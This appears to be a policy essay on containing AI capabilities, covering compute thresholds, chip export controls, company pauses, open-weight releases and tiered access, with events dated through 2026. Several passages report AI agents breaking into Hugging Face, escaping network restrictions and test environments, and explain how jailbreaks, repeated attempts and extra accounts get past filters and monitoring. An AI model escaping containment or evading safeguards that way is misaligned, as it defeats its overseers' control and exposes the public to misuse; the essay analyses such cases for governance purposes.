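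Decentralised training spreads the work over computers in many places. The operations still count, so the developer has the same legal duties, but officials can no longer find the training run by looking for a giant data centre. At a hundred trillion operations a second each, 10,000 gaming cards could do the 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations in about 83 days if they worked perfectly together. In practice they would take much longer, because home internet connections are slow and each card can hold only a small part of a large model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out, however, that reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards good answers, requires fewer updates between machines than pre-training, so it is easier to decentralise.

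### When the dangerous model was always small

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make the more basic objection that American policy wrongly assumes the danger to national security grows with the computing power used to train large language models. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on images of American and allied warships. No plausible threshold on training compute would cover such systems.

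This is a strong argument against using computing power as a general measure of military danger. It is weaker against thresholds for general-purpose models, which are meant to catch unplanned capabilities that appear first in the largest models. A government can have a threshold for those models and separate rules for military targeting software, as long as it does not assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

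Gupta and Reddie also worry that if officials never specify the harm they want to prevent, the limit will be an arbitrary number that is easy to change when an industry complains. The MTOPS limits support this concern, since the government kept raising them to match the market without saying which weapons work it was still trying to stop.

### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to update the threshold over time. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a new state body would have set the computing threshold from 2027, while the $100 million condition stayed. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and another Assembly analysis describes its successor,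 SB 53, as much narrower. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

If the threshold rises with the budgets of the leading companies, it will keep covering them but exempt developers who later match their earlier capabilities. A threshold fixed at $100 million has a similar effect, because that sum buys more computing every year. To keep covering a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have to fall. If it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, it would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP after five years and would cover a large number of harmless models, many of them made by people with no lawyers and little money.

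An alternative is to test what models can do. Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests of abilities that matter for weapons, along with an assessment of the data, methods and computing power used to build a model. Tests can identify small models that are dangerous and large ones that are harmless. But somebody has to decide which of the many new models to test, and a bad result comes too late if the developer has already published the weights. So it seems best to use computing power to choose some of the models that need testing before release, and the test results to decide what happens to them. Models trained with little computing power but with worrying post-training would need another trigger for testing, such as a strong score on a public hacking test.

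Rules can also apply to companies instead of models. A company's revenue is easier to check than the number of tokens in its training data, and a clever training method can't hide it. The strictest duties in California and New York apply only to companies that meet both a revenue threshold and a computing threshold, so a very rich company that builds a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is exempt. A rule based on revenue alone would close this gap, but it would still not cover a well-funded start-up with no sales or a foreign laboratory that gives its models away. Such organisations may be the first to make a capability available to everyone.

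Rules could also apply to the companies that rent out computing power. Ansari describes proposals to make them check who their customers are, as banks do, and keep records of large training runs. Similar checks could apply to people who rent computers to run models. Of the twenty ways to monitor or restrict inference that Ansari examined, fifteen could use technology that major companies already sell. None was adequate against a capable state that ran its own models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the restrictions built into it.

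*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that cheap open-weight models have made nuclear-style verification insufficient. It proposes instead a worldwide tax on AI products that rises with their potential to help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers could pay less by adding safeguards or contributing to efforts against proliferation. The tax would give companies a reason to be careful even below a training-compute threshold, but a free model has no sales to tax, so its developer would have to be taxed directly. The paper also suggests tariffs and export controls against countries that do not take part.

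### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They noted that more training compute correlates with better performance on standard tests, at above 95%, just as more fissile material can make a bigger explosion. Chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, so officials can count and track them from the factory.

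Under one proposal, sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer. Owners would report resales and moves, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their own location from the time that signals take to reach them from several known places. This method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could then switch itself off if it was in the wrong country, a safeguard that no one can build into uranium.

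Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material and that production is very concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But they consider this concentration temporary, because China has strong reasons to develop its own industry, and they cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling. Better methods can also make up for worse chips. They add that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually, so countries can gain a lot from models that are slightly behind the best.

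Both sides have a point, because they emphasise different stages. For training the very best models, chips may be an even better chokepoint than uranium. Many countries have managed to build centrifuges, but one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading chips. The comparison is much less convincing after training. Every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas once somebody has trained a model, other people can copy it without repeating the training, and they need far fewer chips to run it. The amount of uranium a bomb needs is also largely fixed by physics, while the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite shows that larger training runs tend to produce better models, but not that a given capability will always require the same amount of computing.

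American export controls on AI chips have had mixed results so far. In October 2022 the government restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. The second limit made sense after the experience with clusters, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower connections, and the government restricted those a year later. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies nevertheless trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the rules. The controls may still have slowed them down, because a company with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. That would fit the recent prediction that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

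In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It resembled the computer tiers of 1996, with easy access for close allies, quotas for most other countries and strict denial for adversaries. It also restricted exports of some AI models' weights. Within four months the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule, which it considered burdensome to American industry and harmful to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

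Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls to delay other countries in catching up, but not to stop the technology from spreading. Even a delay requires some consistency between administrations, because a later one can restrict new sales but cannot easily disable chips already delivered, unless they have the kind of lock that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

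## Whether the few who lead will hold back

Export controls and compute thresholds are mostly meant to keep other people from getting a technology. They do little if the companies and governments that already have it sell it, publish it or race one another to improve it. The case for control therefore depends on a third premise, that the few who lead will hold back and will agree with one another to do so.

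### When restraint lasts

An agreement to hold back is more likely to last if it has few members, if they would quickly notice a breach, if nobody loses much by waiting, and if no outsider is about to overtake them. A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth *v* a month to each member, and that a member who secretly breaks the agreement gains an extra *b* a month. The others notice after *d* months, and the agreement collapses. An outsider will make it worthless anyway after about *T* months. A member who keeps to the agreement gets *vT* in total, while one who breaks it immediately gets (*v* + *b*)*d*. Keeping to it pays if

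*b*/*v* < *T*/*d* − 1.

| Outsider catches up after | Others notice a breach after | Restraint pays if *b* is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1 month | 35 times *v* |
| 36 months | 6 months | 5 times *v* |
| 6 months | 1 month | 5 times *v* |
| 6 months | 3 months | *v* |

An outsider six months behind damages an agreement about as much as breaches that stay hidden for six months. A larger group is also more likely to include someone with an unusually large *b*, such as a company running out of money.

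The model assumes that nobody knows exactly when the outsider will catch up. If everyone knew, members would have no reason to hold back in the last *d* months, because the others would notice too late. Some would then break the agreement a little earlier to get ahead of the rest, and this could repeat, with each break coming earlier, until the agreement collapsed.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

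How quickly others notice a breach depends partly on the technology. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. If armed forces and businesses use it for almost everything, a close inspection also exposes many unrelated secrets, so governments are reluctant to allow it. Control is hardest when a technology has both problems:

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
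|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles: easiest to limit | Warships and aircraft: limits are possible with little inspection |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, which states can tolerate | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

During the Cold War the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. Even a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a device for taking down satellites.

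Limits on AI would be hard to inspect for two reasons. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for a thief, and the same model may write a hospital's letters and an army's supply plans. An inspector able to confirm that a company had stopped a dangerous kind of training would probably also see its most valuable methods. These problems don't make agreement impossible, and they can't explain every failure to agree, since governments sometimes refuse to limit a weapon simply because it is useful. Frontier training still needs huge data centres, which are easier to detect than the abilities of the models inside them. An agreement on the amount of computing would therefore be easier to check than one on dangerous abilities, though it would have the same weaknesses as a compute threshold.

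### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is probably the best-known case of scientists holding back, and it was narrower than people often remember. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later recalled that laboratories around the world observed it.

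The conditions for restraint were unusually good. The technique was about a year old, few laboratories had mastered it, and most of them depended on a small number of public funders. Researchers knew one another and wanted to publish, so they would have found it hard to benefit from a secret experiment. There was also no industry yet, since Genentech, the first big company based on the technique, was founded in 1976.

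About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For example, researchers would do some experiments only in weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The group also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous work. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded. It later relaxed them as experience suggested the hazards were smaller than feared.

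Scientists found the rules harder to follow as the rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat insulin gene, a step towards making insulin in bacteria, and used a carrier for the gene that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach was minor, but it came soon after companies became interested in the field. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules while publicly funded researchers still lead a field, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate. Corporate scientists have dominated AI research for years.

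### Mirror life

*Mirror life* would be made of mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. A mirror bacterium's proteins, for example, would consist of right-handed building blocks instead of the left-handed ones in natural proteins. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. One of the 38, the biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

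In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. The scientists disagree mostly about the steps that come before making a living cell. Mirror molecules could be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would make them much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

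Scientists give up little by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) judged that making one was likely at least a decade away, so nobody has to abandon a product or a lead, and no outsider is close. Scientists can also stop before anyone knows how to make one, when restraint can work without having to deny others the means. The agreement has not yet had a hard test, which would come if a laboratory had nearly made a mirror bacterium and had developed a profitable drug along the way.

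### OpenAI's pauses

AI companies had much more to lose by waiting when OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited early evidence about Astra, as well as an earlier incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered some of its reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks. By 1 September the company was preparing to release Astra widely, with only trusted testers getting its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios'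 *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

OpenAI paused a second time after an agent meant to look up information got past its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the training run involved, but kept ChatGPT running. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest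 model over security concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November.

These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop its most valuable work. But OpenAI paused because its own models were getting out of control, which threatened the company as well as the public. The pauses also lasted less than a month in total, while the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking. A six-month pause could erase a company's whole lead over those models, and a closed competitor such as Anthropic would probably pass it much sooner. The followers might slow down too, because they would have no newer model to distil, but a company can't count on that.

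A joint pause would solve part of this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies may find it hard to agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said laboratories may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and as monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. 北京商报 reports that after Anthropic's models escaped from test environments, the company moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

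The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted to go slower, and each did so a little, but they also had strong reasons not to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Altman said, however, that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would remove one source of pressure to move fast.

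The agreement the companies signed falls far short of a pause. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for several layers of auditing, including by outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary, and Amodei described the accord as only "a start". It may make breaches of safety practice easier to see, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

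In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that slowing frontier AI development would require the laboratories to act together and governments to change incentives and help with monitoring. OpenAI promised detailed proposals later. Governments would probably have to be involved anyway, since competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law.

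### The December dispute over cryptography

A company may lose much less by keeping a discovery secret than by stopping its research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks that AI found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm.

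Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

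The dispute is about whether the research itself should also stop. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all the laboratories did so. The National Security Agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

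Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to fix a system. But she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same thing. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this is also a common view among cryptographers.)

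The companies' own account supports Goldwasser. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately within months, a third with an equally strong model could probably do so too, just as academics rediscovered GCHQ's public-key encryption. Getting such a model might take the third laboratory several months, so secrecy about the methods can delay the discovery of the weaknesses for a while, but can't keep them hidden for good.

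The secrecy was relatively easy to maintain. VandeHei reports that the government and the laboratories began talking in the summer and kept their conversations private for months. Few companies seem to have taken part (VandeHei names three), and none of those three sells code-breaking, so they lost little by keeping quiet. Getting the same companies to withhold a model that writes better software would be much harder, even if it was also better at breaking codes.

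Stopping the research, unlike keeping the results quiet, would also prevent the companies from learning which systems were weak, while a foreign laboratory might find out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the warnings confused even security experts in the week before the joint statement, when cryptocurrencies plunged. Withholding results works better if the holders also agree in advance on what to tell the public.

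### Washington and Beijing

Any wider agreement would have to include China, whose companies make the best open-weight models. Condon reports that in September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

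The Brookings collection, by American and Chinese contributors, is more specific about misuse by non-state actors. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines that would make models in both countries refuse certain help with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons. This would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. He also suggests that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and that they set up hotlines. If a terrorist group made its attack on one country look like the work of the other, officials could use the hotlines to clear up the mistake before it led to a wider conflict.

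These proposals meet several of the conditions for restraint. There are only two main parties, neither wants terrorists to attack its power grid, and neither would lose a technological lead by setting up a hotline. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, doubts that the proposals would be enough. Computers and biological laboratories don't need the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier, and he expects cooperation to succeed only if the major powers stop using the same technologies against each other. He adds that China and Taiwan should eventually find a form of coexistence that both accept, which suggests that the difficulty extends far beyond AI policy.

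Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, thinks cooperation is achievable if it deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and leaves room for economic development. He prefers stronger institutions and technical safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI, because such limits could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out the most important measure for containment, which is an agreement between the two governments on which models nobody should publish. They would need one because common rules on what models refuse to do work for services but not for downloaded models.

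### One publisher is enough

A single capable developer can undo the others' restraint by publishing its model weights. Suppose five developers reach a dangerous ability in months 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, and only the last two publish. Anyone can then download a model with that ability in month 6, however long the first three keep theirs private. Persuading the fourth developer to hold back as well would delay public access only until month 7.

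The benefit of persuading one publisher depends on how far behind the next one is. In 2026 the gap was small. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did better on the Chrome test, in July. If Z.ai had kept its model private, hobbyists would probably have waited only a little longer for one at least as good. As the number of capable developers grows, so does the chance that at least one of them will publish, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse.

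The closed developers' restraint still has some value, because withholding their models gives defenders the months before an open-weight model catches up. But defenders get no more time than that, however long the developers hold back.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, who had recently been the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that it had largely disappeared. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese laboratories might have much better models that they haven't released. If American companies can't tell how close their competitors are, they have a reason to keep going even when they would prefer to wait.

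### Why developers publish, and who might stop them

Developers and supporters of open-weight models have serious reasons for publishing them. One is that small defenders also need good tools. A security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see how attacks are changing, and he worries that restrictions on American models will leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate future attacks. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may never get on a company's list of trusted testers, but can download an open-weight model without permission.

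Publishing a model also helps a company compete with a stronger rival. Few customers will pay a high price for the second-best closed model, but many will use a good open one that they can run cheaply and adapt. A company in this position would lose its main selling point by holding back, so *b* is large even though its model is not the best.

For customers abroad, independence from American companies is probably the most persuasive reason to use open-weight models. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on either model would have had to find a replacement at once, but nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that was already on its own computers. Attempts to deny access can therefore increase demand for open-weight models.

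The US government has been reluctant to restrict open release. In July 2024 an agency of the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify limits on open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on American ones. More recent measures, such as chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, are meant to slow Chinese developers but do not address publication. A ban on publishing by American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Courts might also strike it down, because the judges in Bernstein's encryption case treated source code as protected speech, though model weights may be different.

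Beijing has more direct influence over the companies that matter most, but it also has more to lose by holding back. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open weights and that researchers think this is helping it close the gap with the United States. A government that is behind has little reason to give up that advantage. Beijing might change its mind if criminals used a Chinese model against Chinese banks or hospitals, or if Chinese companies took the lead and had more to gain by keeping their models private. Alibaba has already kept one of its strongest models private without any treaty.

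## Restricting who may use the strongest models

A company that keeps its model's weights private can still sell access to the model, but it has to decide whom to serve and which requests to answer. Companies usually combine several controls because each one has an obvious workaround.

### What each layer stops

Most of the other layers depend on withholding the weights and letting customers use the model only through a service, which Anderljung and Hazell call *structured access*. Anyone could download early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and switch off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Withholding the weights prevents this, but it does not stop a rival from training an equally good model or distilling the withheld one.

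Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that check the request, the answer or both. This stops casual misuse. A more determined person can look for a *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway, or split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. If a filter stops 99% of attempts at a dangerous request, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

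Monitoring helps because the company can count the attempts. If it closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker has only a 5% chance of getting an answer first. But using 20 accounts brings the chance back to 63%. *Identity checks* make the extra accounts harder to get. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers' identities as banks do and comparing customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. Attackers can get around such checks with borrowed accounts and front companies, and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complained about in February suggest that ordinary checks are not very strict.

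Nobody monitors a model that an attacker runs privately. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says he thinks this lack of monitoring matters more than the abilities of the best restricted model. He thinks that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once.

Strict filters also hinder people whose job is to find security flaws. Companies therefore offer tiers of access, giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers for security professionals. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using those of its models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In June OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and Axios reported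 that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests. A successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November.

Access tiers keep out anonymous criminals, but a vetted user can misuse their access or carelessly let somebody else in. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of either failure, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

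All these layers become useless if somebody steals the weights. A company can encrypt them, give very few employees access and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Such a limit works well for large models because they take so long to copy. A model with 753 billion parameters, like GLM-5.3, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take almost nine days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. Text answers contain far less data, so they can still get through. An insider who can change the limit is harder to stop, and it was an insider who took Urenco's centrifuge blueprints.

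### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off between misuse and use can be written as the product of two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The *targetedness ratio* is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that benefit it removes. If the product is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

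Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate requests, and the average misuse does 200 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. The value ratio is then 0.2. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 5% of legitimate requests has a targetedness ratio of 18. The product of the two ratios is 3.6, which is above 1, so the filter is worth having.

This changes once there is a good open-weight model. If blocked criminals can switch to it and still do 80% of the damage, the filter prevents only a fifth of the harm it used to. If blocked defenders can't switch, perhaps because their employers forbid it, the product falls to 0.72. A filter can therefore become harmful even if it still separates criminals from defenders as well as it did before.

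Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions are warranted in some cases, including the design of poisons, because the harm could be severe and is hard to limit afterwards. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, set it to favor them instead, and ran it on a 2015 laptop for a few hours. It produced over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the known nerve agents.

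Few people have a good reason to want such a list, so a filter on toxic results would hinder few legitimate users, and an approval process could give access to the researchers who need them. But the two researchers had built their program from public data and software, so withholding one company's program would not stop a capable chemist from building another. Anderljung and Hazell expect controls on making the chemicals to matter more.

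Attackers and defenders ask models for the same hacking help, so a user's identity is often better evidence of intent than the request. This is a good argument for vetting users instead of relying on filters.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied this idea to a whole model when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to take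 full control of a computer.

Some outsiders, including the software developer Simon Willison, thought this caution was reasonable (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to the model on the day of the announcement and then used it regularly. They provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but were reportedly not using the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors. The users seem not to have copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out once it knew. But if a few curious people could get access within a day, a foreign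 intelligence service might have done so too.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would get access to the model if they met the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools eventually. A list that long could exclude hardly anyone, so restricting access made sense only as a temporary measure. Before general release, Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built such safeguards yet.

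Ten days later, Anthropic already had hundreds of millions of people using Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against its use for hacking. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. Perhaps the safeguards had been almost ready on 2 June, or perhaps Anthropic had decided that imperfect ones would do. At the launch, it said that people would probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, at some point. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to catch people who used them. It therefore kept customers' data for 30 days, which it said had real downsides for its relationships with customers.

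### The June order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

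Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its description is accurate, the suspected misuse was the same thing defenders do every day.

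Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Willison, who had supported the restriction in April, called the order "nuts". Both models returned on 1 July.

The order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model within hours. Four days later, on 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model. CAISI rated its hacking ability only about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still offered, but nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2 or see what people did with it.

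An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and after what had happened to Anthropic, other companies had good reason to cooperate. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how well the tests work. Early access might give officials a few weeks to warn the people who run vulnerable systems, but it doesn't help with models from companies outside the framework, such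 as Z.ai.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened safeguards. Selected security partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

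Z.ai also planned a "trusted access" programme that would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Such a restriction makes sense for a service, but much less for a model that people can download. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It defended publishing the model by arguing that small security teams and volunteer developers need good tools as much as large companies do.

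The two-week hold was also incomplete. Z.ai apparently published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the full model. Anthropic later found that the Flash version could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026). By the end of September, people were sharing copies of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards.

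In Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues had it and Mythos Preview try to build working exploits, meaning attacks that actually make use of a flaw. The table compares their result with Z.ai's own tests, which used the newer Mythos 5:

| Test | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits (GLM-5.3 made 410 attempts) | Anthropic | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
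| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
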